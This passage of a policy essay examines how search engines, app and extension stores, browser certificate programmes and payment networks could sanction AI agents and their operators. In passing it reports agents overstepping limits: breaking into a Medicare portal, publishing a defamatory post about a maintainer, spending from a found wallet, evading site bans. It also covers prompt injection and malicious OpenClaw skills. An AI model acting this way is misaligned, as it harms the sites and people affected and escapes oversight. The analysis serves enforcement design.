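Seizing domains was slow and expensive. Luxury brands had to find the shop, file a legal claim and wait days or weeks for a judge. Because the legal process could cost 50 to 100 times as much as the domain, brands saved up their claims and seized hundreds or thousands of domains at a time, which gave sellers even longer to trade. A seller could buy a new domain in minutes for a few dollars and get it ranking within 24 hours.

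The study found that just 52 marketing campaigns accounted for 58 per cent of the bad results. The researchers could often use patterns in a page's code to identify the campaign that made it. In tests, their software picked the right campaign 86.8 per cent of the time, against 1.9 per cent for random guessing. A search engine that recognises a campaign can penalise all its sites together, so buying one more domain gains the seller very little.

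These results are more than ten years old, and search engines now detect spam very differently. AI agents have probably changed how the sellers work too. An agent can register domains and build shops continuously, and if it writes new code for each shop, the patterns that exposed the campaigns may disappear. Google's recent figures don't show whether search engines or sellers are ahead, because they measure penalties, not lost sales.

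### Agents that publish

Search penalties should work best against an agent that runs a content farm, a site full of low-quality articles that earns money from advertising. Such a site needs a steady flow of new visitors, and many of them come from search. If Google demotes the site and stops serving ads on it, the site may not be worth running.

Removal from search results is less effective against a fake shop. Google tries to keep scam pages out of its results, but a shop can also reach victims through links on social media or in text messages. Those links still work after Google removes the shop from its index, because the shop itself stays online.

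Defamatory pages are even harder for search engines to handle. Google demotes sites that receive many valid copyright complaints, and it uses defamation complaints in a similar way. This works against a site that constantly publishes attacks, but a single post, like the one an agent wrote about the matplotlib maintainer, would produce few complaints. Removing the post from search results would still help him a good deal, because the people most likely to be misled are those who search for his name.

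None of this affects an agent that breaks into a portal or overloads a server, because the agent has no page to demote. Google's spam policies have a rule against automated queries to Google itself, such as those from a program that collects search results without permission, but this rule doesn't help the owner of an overloaded wiki.

### Demoting the operator's own site

Google could in principle demote an operator's website for what its agents do elsewhere. A manual action can already cover an entire site, and some existing penalties are for conduct other than manipulating rankings. In 2026, for example, Google announced a penalty for back button hijacking, in which a site stops visitors from returning to the page they came from. Search Engine Roundtable's *April May 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) says that Google sent notices to sites that would face action if they didn't change.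 Sending similar notices seems a sensible way to introduce a rule about agents.

Evidence of an agent's misbehavior would be much harder for Google to get than evidence of back button hijacking, which it can check for by visiting the site. Google can't see what Comet does in Amazon's store, so it would have to rely on complaints from the sites that agents visit, and some of those sites compete with the agents' operators.

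Google would also need proof of who operated the agent. A Web Bot Auth signature could provide this because the operator publishes its key on its own domain, which would also identify the site to demote. But operators that don't sign their agents' requests would be much harder to catch, so the penalty would give a careless operator a good reason to stop signing.

Even a well-founded penalty would have uneven effects. A new operator that needs people to discover it could lose most of its potential customers. Perplexity would lose some, but people who have already installed Comet don't need a search engine to find it. Anyone who searched for Perplexity by name would get worse results. An agent that someone runs at home with OpenClaw has no operator's site to demote.

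Search demotion makes most sense against an operator whose whole business is misconduct, such as a site that sells an agent for getting around ticket limits. It would make the product harder to find while harming few innocent users.

### When an assistant chooses the sources

AI assistants can make a search penalty more severe, because a site that the assistant leaves out could lose the reader altogether. Someone reading a list of results can scroll past the first few, but an assistant draws its answer from a handful of pages, and the user may never see the others.

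Google and Microsoft have both extended their spam rules to AI answers. Google now counts attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine as spam, and Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) says Google has also warned sites against buying citations in AI answers. The penalties are the same as for ordinary search, so a site that tries to manipulate AI answers may also fall in the ordinary results.

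Bing has a more specific rule that prohibits prompt injection against the language models it uses, with demotion or delisting as the penalty, as Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reported. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft has since expanded the rule into a full section that also covers its assistant, Copilot, and now prohibits text engineered to trigger citations.

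This rule partly fills a gap in Safe Browsing, whose published categories don't clearly cover pages that fool only agents. But it protects Microsoft's models, so a page with hidden instructions that work on Comet but not on Copilot might not break it.

Search penalties can also be narrower than a browser warning when a stranger has planted the instructions. If outsiders post spam on an otherwise decent site, Google generally limits the manual action to the affected pages. A shop with one malicious review could therefore lose only that product's page from the results.

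Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* noted that Bing's guidelines now also cover "grounding API results". Grounding means giving a model search results to base its answer on, and an API lets other companies' software request those results. A site that Bing delists could therefore also disappear from the answers of other companies' assistants that rely on Bing to find sources.

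The same kind of exclusion could work on agents. Suppose an assistant needs a contract translated and hires a translation agent. The translation agent depends on assistants for customers, much as a shop depends on a search engine, so it would lose business if they excluded it. The rules for web pages would need additions, because an agent can overcharge a customer or leak a contract without publishing anything. The assistant's maker would also have to recognise a banned agent that came back under a new name. Otherwise, exclusion would cost the agent's operator no more than the handbag sellers paid for a new domain.

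## App stores, extension stores and certificate programmes

App stores require developers to register and submit an app for review before the public can download it. The store can therefore refuse a harmful app before it reaches anyone and make it harder for a banned developer to return. A banned handbag seller, by contrast, could be selling again within a day because nobody had to approve a new website.

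### From registration to remote disabling

App stores first check the app maker's identity. Apple turned away more than 138,000 attempts to enrol in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google verifies the people who publish on Google Play and is extending this to the rest of Android. Students and hobbyists can skip the full checks if they share an app with only a limited number of devices.

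The stores then review submitted apps. Apple's software flags suspicious submissions and its staff examine them. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and keeps checking afterwards because an app can change. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as harmless, such as calculators or puzzles, and were then changed to commit fraud. A store can also close the developer's account.

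Removing an app from a store doesn't remove it from people's phones, so Google and Apple can also act on the device. Google Play Protect, which is built into Android, scans installed apps from any source and can warn the user or block the app. Apple says that in one month it stopped 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps from unapproved sources. Zittrain wanted regulators to leave this kind of remote control alone.

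### What the yearly counts leave out

| 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | over 2 million submissions, out of 9.1 million | over 1.75 million apps |
| App makers' accounts closed | 193,000 | over 80,000 |

The two columns aren't really comparable. Apple counts submissions, and nearly 800,000 of its rejections were updates to existing apps. Google counts apps and doesn't say how many it reviewed, so nobody can calculate a rejection rate to compare with Apple's 22 per cent.

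Google's numbers have also fallen sharply, from 333,000 banned accounts in 2023 to 158,000 in 2024. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* takes the decline as a sign that developers are submitting fewer malicious apps, and Google similarly says that its protections discourage offenders. That may be right, but the count would also fall if offenders had become better at passing review. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many harmful apps got through. Neither company's report gives that figure or the number of legitimate apps rejected by mistake.

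Apple's and Google's app stores both ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Yet Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cites research that found these apps widely available in the stores, with more than $100 million in revenue. Their makers often added the banned feature after the app had passed review. Apple disputed the senators' claims about its store, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a separate Wired investigation that found over 400 apps that could make such images. Sherman works for UltraViolet, a group that campaigns against these apps.

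### Apple, Google and Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has much more bargaining power with Apple than a small app maker does. In January 2026 people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and sharing them on X. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores "until X's policy violations are addressed", according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). The stores' rules prohibited such images. The senators added that both companies had acted much faster when the government wanted them to remove apps for reporting immigration enforcement.

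Neither store removed X or Grok. Apple's response became public only when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to the senators on 30 January. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes the letter. Apple found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After the next submissions, it decided X had largely fixed its problems, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok.

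Over the same period xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some places. NBC News found that people could still get round some of these limits by rewording their requests. Apple's threat probably helped, although politicians and campaigners were also pressing xAI. Much less is known about Google's part. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that neither company published a reply to the senators, and the leaked letter covers only Apple. Grok was still in both stores in December, as Sherman complained.

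Refusing updates is a milder sanction than removal, and it pressures any company that wants to release new features. But it leaves the old version available, which in this case was the version people were complaining about.

In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, from the App Store after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). In Grok's case, too, Apple acted after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, 9to5Mac reported. Stores that depend on complaints will do little about an intrusion like the Medicare breach, which the victim didn't notice.

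### Apps and extensions that contain agents

An app with an AI agent inside it is harder to review than a calculator app. The model usually runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can replace it the day after approval without submitting an update. Even if the model stays the same, a reviewer who asks the agent to book a restaurant learns little about what it will do when a user asks for a place in a gym class that is already full.

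Reviewers can still check the fixed parts of the app, such as which data on the phone the agent can read and whether it asks before spending money. A store could also require every agent it carries to sign its web requests. An operator that disguised its agent would then risk being removed from the store, which would be a much stronger reason to be honest than a complaint from one website. But the store, like a search engine, would depend on websites for evidence.

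Google has one tool aimed at visitors, called "device recall", which it launched as a test version in 2025. It helps the maker of an Android app recognise a device that has abused its service, even after a reset. A shop could use it to refuse orders from a phone whose agent had defrauded the shop. It wouldn't help against an agent visiting the shop's website from a data centre, and the shop might also refuse orders from someone who later bought the phone second-hand.

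Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, matter more for local agents. A website may not be able to tell an agent working through an extension from its user, but the extension store can act against the extension without telling them apart. Google reviews extensions for the Chrome Web Store, and when it removes a malicious one, it can also disable installed copies in Chrome.

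Review before listing is less useful here. An extension has to state which websites it wants to read and change, and a general-purpose agent needs access to all of them. A program that steals passwords would request the same access. The agent's behaviour also depends on instructions it receives from a model after installation, so the store has to rely heavily on later reports. Users can also install an extension without going through the store.

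### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Agents also have their own marketplaces, such as ClawHub, which distributes "skills", add-ons that give OpenClaw agents new abilities. In February 2026 Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (about 12 per cent) were malicious, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The security company Bitdefender put the share at roughly 17 per cent of the early skills it analysed.

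A single campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. They looked like useful tools, such as a YouTube video summariser, but told the user to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. Secure Blink, a security vendor, dates the campaign's first wave of at least 14 malicious skills to 27–29 January, and counts more than 230 across ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub by 1 February.

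A malicious skill can do more damage than a malicious calculator app. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so it can act through any account the agent is logged in to. If a malicious skill makes an agent place fraudulent orders, the shop would be wrong to blame the agent's user, who is also a victim.

OpenClaw's creator first added a way for users to report skills. The project then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. OpenClaw computes a hash of each skill, as Safe Browsing does with web addresses, according to TechInformed. It also uploads the full skill for an AI tool to analyse, because a hash only identifies files that someone has already examined, and changing one character produces a new hash. Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal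 to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace* reports that ClawHub blocks downloads of malicious skills and puts warnings on suspicious ones. OpenClaw repeats the scan every day, but ITDigest quotes the project as conceding that it "won't catch everything".

The scan is meant to protect the agent's user. A skill for getting round a ticket site's purchase limit does what the user wants and contains no malware, so it might well pass. ClawHub could ban such skills under a separate rule, but OpenClaw runs on people's own machines, and users could get the skills from GitHub instead.

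### How browsers decide which certificates to accept

Browser makers also decide which certificate authorities to trust to vouch for websites. This may be the closest existing model for dealing with agent operators, because browser makers penalise an authority for vouching carelessly, even if it hasn't attacked anyone itself.

Suppose an online shop wants browsers to connect to it securely. It applies to a certificate authority, which checks that the shop controls its domain and then signs a certificate linking the domain to the shop's public key. When a customer visits, the browser checks the signature and traces it back to one of the authority's top-level certificates, called roots. If the shop's certificate doesn't lead back to a root on the browser's list of accepted roots, the customer gets a warning page.

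Each browser maker's root programme decides which roots go on its list. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for Chrome. Authorities have to follow a common rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, and Google cannot grant exceptions to it. Auditors inspect each authority every year. Since 15 June 2026, authorities have also had to enter each new website certificate in a public log before issuing it.

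Certificate authorities must publish a report whenever they break the rules, however small the effect. In 2026, for example, Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, missed a deadline to state in its policy document that it follows Chrome's rules, and it filed a public incident report (aaron, 2026).

The logs also allow a gradual penalty. A log gives each certificate a timestamp, and Chrome can refuse certificates from a particular authority if their earliest timestamp is later than a chosen date. The authority can't get round this by backdating new certificates. Certificates from before the cut-off keep working until they expire, so the websites that bought them have time to find another supplier.

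### Symantec, Entrust and the 2025 removals

| Authority | Chrome's plan or notice | Last date for new certificates | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Chrome rejected them in two stages during 2018 |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Worked until they expired |

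Symantec's case began in January 2017, when someone posted publicly about a series of questionable certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says the investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. There had been a separate incident in 2015. Google no longer trusted Symantec's existing certificates, so Chrome rejected them in two stages. In April 2018 it began rejecting those issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk, and that October it began rejecting the rest. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

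Entrust lost its place in Chrome's root programme mainly because of how it handled its mistakes. Writing for the programme in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) listed nine grounds, including deliberate rule violations, late and incomplete incident reports, broken promises and a habit of blaming others. He gave examples for each, so outsiders could check the charges. Entrust had two chances to explain how it would improve, and Google found neither answer convincing. Dickson did not rule out Entrust regaining Chrome's trust.

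Chrome couldn't apply this decision on iPhones, because Apple doesn't let it use its own list of roots there, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). But Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, set their own cut-offs for Entrust later in November 2024, according to DigiCert, which was advertising replacement certificates to Entrust's customers.

In 2025 Google removed Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again cited compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, but gave no itemised list like the one for Entrust. Google gave the two authorities about two months' notice and warned that it could act sooner if they broke the rules in the meantime.

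Chrome uses the same kind of cut-off for routine changes, so losing a root doesn't always mean that a certificate authority did something wrong. On 1 July 2026 Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from three DigiCert roots because Google wants roots that serve only websites (DigiCert, *Google Chrome Root Removal*, 2026).

### A similar programme for agent operators

An operator that signs its agents' requests vouches, in a loose sense, for its users. A site that lets in ChatGPT agent depends on OpenAI to deal with abusive users, much as a browser depends on a certificate authority to check websites.

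Large sites and reverse proxies could set up a joint programme with published rules. The rules might require operators to answer complaints within a day, suspend users who attack websites, and never disguise an agent after a site has refused it. Operators would also have to publish a report on each serious failure by a deadline. If the deadline were one week, OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach would itself have broken the rules, and that violation would have been much easier to judge than the intrusion.

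The Entrust case suggests judging operators by their record over time. Excluding an operator after one incident would mostly punish its other customers. If the operator admits the failure and fixes the cause, sites have good reason to keep accepting its agents, but they lose that reason if it repeatedly breaks its promises.

Sites could then withdraw trust in an operator from a set date, roughly as happens with certificates. They might refuse anyone who signed up with the operator after 1 March but give existing users until September to move to a competitor. The operator would start losing new business immediately, but few people would have their agent stop working overnight.

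Web Bot Auth can't yet let sites block an operator's new users while still serving its existing ones. An operator creates a new signature for every request, so refusing signatures made after 1 March would cut off all of its users on the same day. Sites would need a credential showing when each user joined, with the date confirmed by someone other than the operator.

### Where the comparison breaks down

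The biggest difficulty is proving what an agent did. If a certificate authority issues a certificate it shouldn't have, the certificate carries the authority's signature and anyone can find it in a public log. But the evidence against an agent is mostly in the private records of the website and the agent's operator, and either could have a reason to alter them. A signature on the agent's requests helps to show only whose agent it was.

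Publishing every agent's actions in a similar log would solve this, but the loss of privacy would be unacceptable. Certificates are public documents anyway, whereas agents' actions include people's shopping and medical searches. It might be better for the site and the agent to sign a receipt for important actions, such as a purchase or a cancellation, and disclose it only in a dispute. Enforcers could also run controlled tests like the one Cloudflare used on Perplexity, though these work only for misconduct that a tester can provoke.

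There are also no agreed rules for operators of AI agents. Cloudflare's conditions for its list of verified bots are only one company's rules. Certificate authorities and browser makers at least agree that an authority must check who controls a domain. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether a customer's agent may use a shopping site that has barred it, so an auditor would have no agreed standard to check operators against.

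An operator also has to vouch for much more than a certificate authority does. The authority can check who controls a domain before it signs a certificate, but an operator can't check in advance how millions of users will behave. Someone who joined years before the cut-off could start attacking websites the day after it.

Losing trust would also hurt an operator less than losing a certificate would hurt a shop. Browsers would warn customers away from the shop, but the operator could switch to local agents, which can work without signing their requests. Sites could respond by refusing all unsigned requests, but that would also block most people browsing for themselves.

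## Payment networks

A local agent can look exactly like its user to a shop, but it still has to pay for anything it buys. Card networks can refuse to process the payment, and they have long used that power against merchants who cheat their customers.

### How a card payment works

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes five parties to a card payment. Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket online. She is the cardholder, and the bank that gave her the card is the issuing bank. The ticket site is the merchant, and its own bank is the acquiring bank, or acquirer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks.

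The ticket site sends the card number and the price to its acquirer, which uses the network to ask the issuing bank for approval. The bank checks the amount, the type of merchant and the money available, then approves or declines. If it approves, it sets the $100 aside and usually transfers it to the acquirer within about a day.

If the ticket never arrives, or the woman doesn't recognise the charge, she can ask her bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The acquirer returns the money, then recovers it from the ticket site and charges the site a fee. Cardholders can often request a chargeback months after the purchase, and if the site has vanished by then, the acquirer bears the loss.

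Acquirers therefore have good reason to be careful about their merchants. Many refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. Those that accept them may charge 10 per cent or more of sales, and they commonly hold back another 10 per cent for 90 to 180 days to cover later chargebacks.

Mastercard runs a shared blocklist of merchants called MATCH, and acquirers supply the names. An acquirer that closes a merchant's account for fraud, excessive chargebacks or certain other reasons must add the merchant to the list within five days, according to Chargebacks911's *High Risk Knowledge Guide*. Tagada (2026) reports that acquirers must check MATCH before approving a new merchant, and that a listing can last five years and covers the people behind the business. A banned merchant therefore can't escape it just by registering a new company in the same person's name.

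Only acquirers and payment processors (companies that handle payments for merchants) can see the list, according to ChargebackStop. A merchant may therefore learn of its listing only when a bank turns it down. The reasons for listing in Paystand's *High-Risk Merchant Lists and MATCH* include the use of a merchant's stolen identity to open the account, so an innocent business can end up on the list too.

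### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that payment is a chokepoint comes from two studies of spam. The first, *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), looked for the part of the spam business that sellers would find hardest to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and followed them to shops selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Forty-five "affiliate programmes" ran these shops and paid spammers a commission on each sale. The researchers then tried to make 120 purchases from the shops, using prepaid Visa cards from a company that gave them the transaction records. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and the records showed which acquiring bank had handled each one.

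There were only 13 acquirers, and three of them handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods advertised in the spam. That figure is weighted by the number of spam links, not by sales. It is also based on the assumption that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases largely confirmed.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single company had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains. But a seller could replace a domain for under a dollar, while Levchenko and colleagues found no one who would provide a new merchant account in less than five days. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months and saw only one new bank.

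"Click Trajectories", a 2011 paper on spam, suggested that American issuing banks could refuse certain types of payment to the few acquirers that served spammers. This would avoid having to persuade banks in countries where the sales might be legal.

### What happened after complaints

McCoy and several of the same researchers then studied what happened when someone put pressure on the banks. Over about two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 programmes selling pirated software. They completed 429, which went through 30 banks.

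During this time, companies whose brands the sellers abused began complaining to the card networks. A brand owner would make a test purchase to find out which merchant account received the payment. The network then told the acquirer to deal with the seller or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained details of about 170 complaints, and in nearly all cases the account stopped appearing within 30 days.

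They also checked what the seller did after an account went out of use:

| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| An account at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. The share that stopped taking payments was only slightly higher for accounts with complaints than for those without, but the two trades differed. Among software sellers, purchases stopped after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints (38 per cent), against 18 per cent of those without. Among pharmacies, they stopped after 4 of 32 (13 per cent), against 18 per cent of those without. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and brand owners chose their own targets.

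Changing banks was still expensive. A seller could lose weeks of sales and all the money the old bank had held back, probably more than $1 million in many cases. The test purchase that started the process cost a few tens of dollars.

McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large software maker went after every programme and each new account it opened. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost immediately. Forum posts from the time support this, including one that read, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM was the sellers' name for pirated software). The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and complaints against it were less thorough.

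### How the sellers adapted

Since a complaint required a test purchase, sellers tried to identify the test buyers. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of a driving licence. These checks also put off real customers. One spammer working for a pharmacy that required photo ID said only about 10 per cent of orders were going through.

Two programmes that sold pirated software dropped the products of the company that had complained but kept selling other companies' products. Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products, so the banks kept the programmes' accounts open.

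Other sellers lied to the banks about their type of business. Every merchant account has a code for this, and in 2010 almost 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments had the right one. After Visa classed pharmacies as high-risk, sellers began to pose as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study about 70 per cent of the payments had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

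A few sellers tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards, without much success, because their customers were ordinary people who could easily go to another shop that took cards. This may be the finding that applies least today, because software can be set up to pay in any currency, however inconvenient that would be for a person.

In a later dissertation, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) concluded that the same approach worked against services that knock websites offline for a fee. Attacking their payment system limited what they could do and made it riskier for them to accept money. The attacks themselves involve no card payment, but customers still have to pay for them. A company that sold agents for overloading websites would have the same weakness.

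### Visa's thresholds in practice

Card networks also monitor merchants without waiting for a brand owner to complain. Visa (2025) counts the fraud reports and disputes against a merchant's online payments each month and divides the total by the number of completed payments. Since 1 April 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region as "excessive" if the ratio is at least 1.5 per cent and the total is at least 1,500.

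For a shop with 100,000 online Visa payments a month, the two conditions meet at the same point:

1,500 ÷ 100,000 = 1.5 per cent

Suppose this shop normally has 900 reports and disputes a month, and agents make 10,000 of its 100,000 sales. If each purchase that an agent gets wrong leads to one dispute, the shop reaches the limit and becomes excessive when agents get 600 purchases wrong, or 6 per cent of those they make.

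The margin is smaller if customers say they never authorised the purchase. The issuing bank may then file a fraud report as well as a dispute, and Visa counts both. In that case 300 bad purchases, or 3 per cent, would be enough.

The payment processor Checkout.com explains the fees in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. The first breach in 12 months normally costs nothing, but after a second one Visa charges $8 for each fraud report or dispute. At 1,500 a month, that comes to $12,000. Visa also monitors acquirers, and if the shop's acquirer has an excessive ratio (0.7 per cent or more), Visa can charge the shop the same fee once its own ratio reaches 0.5 per cent. Our shop would already be over that limit with its usual 900.

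Winning a dispute doesn't remove it from Visa's count, according to Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). However, Visa leaves out disputes that the shop settles early through approved services. So the shop's best defence is probably to refund agents' mistakes quickly, even when it did nothing wrong.

The chargeback for an agent's mistake goes to the shop rather than to the agent's operator, because the operator isn't one of the five parties to the payment. If agents cause too many disputes, the shop's easiest response is to refuse all agents.

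Visa already holds merchants responsible for some of their visitors' misconduct. In an enumeration attack, criminals run large numbers of guessed card numbers through a merchant's checkout to see which ones work. A merchant crosses Visa's limit if it has at least 300,000 of these attempts in a month and they make up at least 20 per cent of its requests for approval. The merchant is also a victim of the attack, but it is the party that can add safeguards to its checkout.

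Networks could target enforcement more accurately if each payment showed which operator's agent had made it. Suppose one operator's agents make a million purchases a month across 10,000 shops, and 30,000 of those purchases end in disputes. Each shop would hardly notice its average of three disputes from that operator, but the network could see that the operator's dispute rate was 3 per cent, twice the limit for a merchant.

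### How agents pay

Several companies have built payment systems for agents since 2025, and some of them would make this kind of count possible.

Visa and Cloudflare announced the Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, and the shop checks the agent's signature against a directory that Visa keeps. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls agents that pass this check "Visa-approved". Visa said at the launch that the signed request includes the agent's intent to view or buy a particular product, along with data that helps the shop recognise the customer.

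Visa relies on the payment credential to show that the user wanted this purchase, because the signature doesn't prove it. Its wider programme for agents, Intelligent Commerce, replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that the user has approved for the agent.

With Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, Mastercard registers an AI agent, and the cardholder approves a token that only this agent can use, within set limits. If the agent misbehaves, the bank can cancel the token and leave the person's card working, which targets the agent much more precisely than closing a shopper's account.

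Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, focuses on proving that the user consented. The user signs a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy. A user who is present signs for the exact basket and price, while one who is away signs instructions in advance, such as to buy two tickets for Friday's concert for no more than $200 in total. If the agent then buys tickets for Saturday, anyone can compare the mandate with the order and see the agent's mistake. The record is less useful if the user asked only for "good seats". AP2 works with cards and other payment methods, so the company behind the method still decides whether to block a payment.

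The x402 protocol, built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, can work without a card network. An agent requests a page, and the server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs a payment from its digital wallet and requests the page again. A service checks the payment, and the server sends the page. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

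Srinivasan (2026) argues in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that the wallet's signature shows which user authorised the agent. That seems too strong, because the signature shows only that the signer had the wallet's key, which an agent can have without the owner's permission. For example, the OpenAI model that spent money from a wallet it had found could have produced a valid signature.

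Srinivasan's other argument for wallets, that they build up a reputation, is better. A site could give easier terms to a wallet that has made 10,000 payments without trouble than to a new one. A banned agent can open another wallet for free, but it would have to start without that history.

Cloudflare announced its own wallets for agents on 4 August 2026, as Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. Galilee, Papper and Galloni say in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that the user sets a budget once and that every payment leaves a receipt, but they don't describe a way to get a refund. The budget still limits the loss, since an agent with $20 in its wallet can't lose more than $20.

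The systems differ most in what happens after a mistake:

| System | Evidence of the user's consent | Who can cut the agent off | Who probably pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The card credential; the signature identifies only the agent | Visa, through its directory; the issuing bank, through the credential | The shop or the cardholder, under card dispute rules |
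| Mastercard Agent Pay | A token that the cardholder approved for one agent | The cardholder, the issuing bank or Mastercard | The shop or the cardholder, under card dispute rules |
| Google's AP2 | A signed mandate | The provider of the payment method | Depends on the payment method, with the mandate as evidence |
| x402 | The wallet's signature | Whoever controls the wallet, by emptying it | The user, unless the seller agrees to a refund |
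| Cloudflare's agent wallets | A budget set in advance | The user, and presumably Cloudflare | The user, up to the budget, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

The last column is uncertain even for cards. American law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase by an agent that the cardholder sent shopping may not count as unauthorised. According to its notices to merchants, Visa already runs a scheme that helps them answer fraud claims by showing that the cardholder took part in the purchase. A signed mandate could be used in much the same way. It would protect the shop if the agent did what the user asked and help the user if it didn't, but it wouldn't make the operator pay in either case.

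### Agents that payment networks can't stop

Revoking a payment credential works well against an agent that buys things, such as one that places fraudulent orders or exceeds its user's spending limit, but it has no effect on an agent that spends no money. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal didn't need a payment card, and neither did the one that published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer.

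A payment network could still put pressure on the operator if the operator sells subscriptions, because that makes it a merchant. Chargebacks alone wouldn't do this, since subscribers may be happy with an agent that gets round other sites' rules, and the sites it harms have no payment to reverse. A harmed site could instead adapt the brand owners' method by buying a subscription, recording what the agent does on the site's pages, and sending the network that evidence with the details of the operator's merchant account. The network would first need a rule against what the agent did, which would be harder to agree on than a ban on counterfeit Viagra.

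Agents could also bypass the card networks by using stablecoins. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people can open cryptocurrency accounts and send money without registering or identifying themselves, and that the payments are irreversible. An agent that loses its card token could keep buying from anyone who accepts stablecoins, and a customer it had cheated would have no bank to ask for a chargeback.

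Few shops are likely to accept stablecoins yet. Allen and colleagues say cryptocurrency is little used for payments, and its supporters still need to show that it serves agents better than existing systems. Srinivasan reports that x402 had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025. But that figure doesn't measure their value, and x402 suits payments of a fraction of a cent.

Stablecoins also have chokepoints. The issuer can often freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, and most people who convert them to ordinary money use an exchange that checks identities. A freeze could stop a thief from spending what an agent had stolen, but only if someone noticed the theft before the tokens left the wallet.

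### The adult games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Valve, which runs the computer games store Steam, removed a large number of adult games. It also banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. About a week later itch.io, a store for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to stop serving both stores because some of their games depicted rape and incest. But the games itch.io hid included many that were legal and had nothing to do with those themes.

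Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to payment processors and their banks instead of to Valve. Valve told the processors that it tried to sell any legal game, but they rejected this and cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its reputation.

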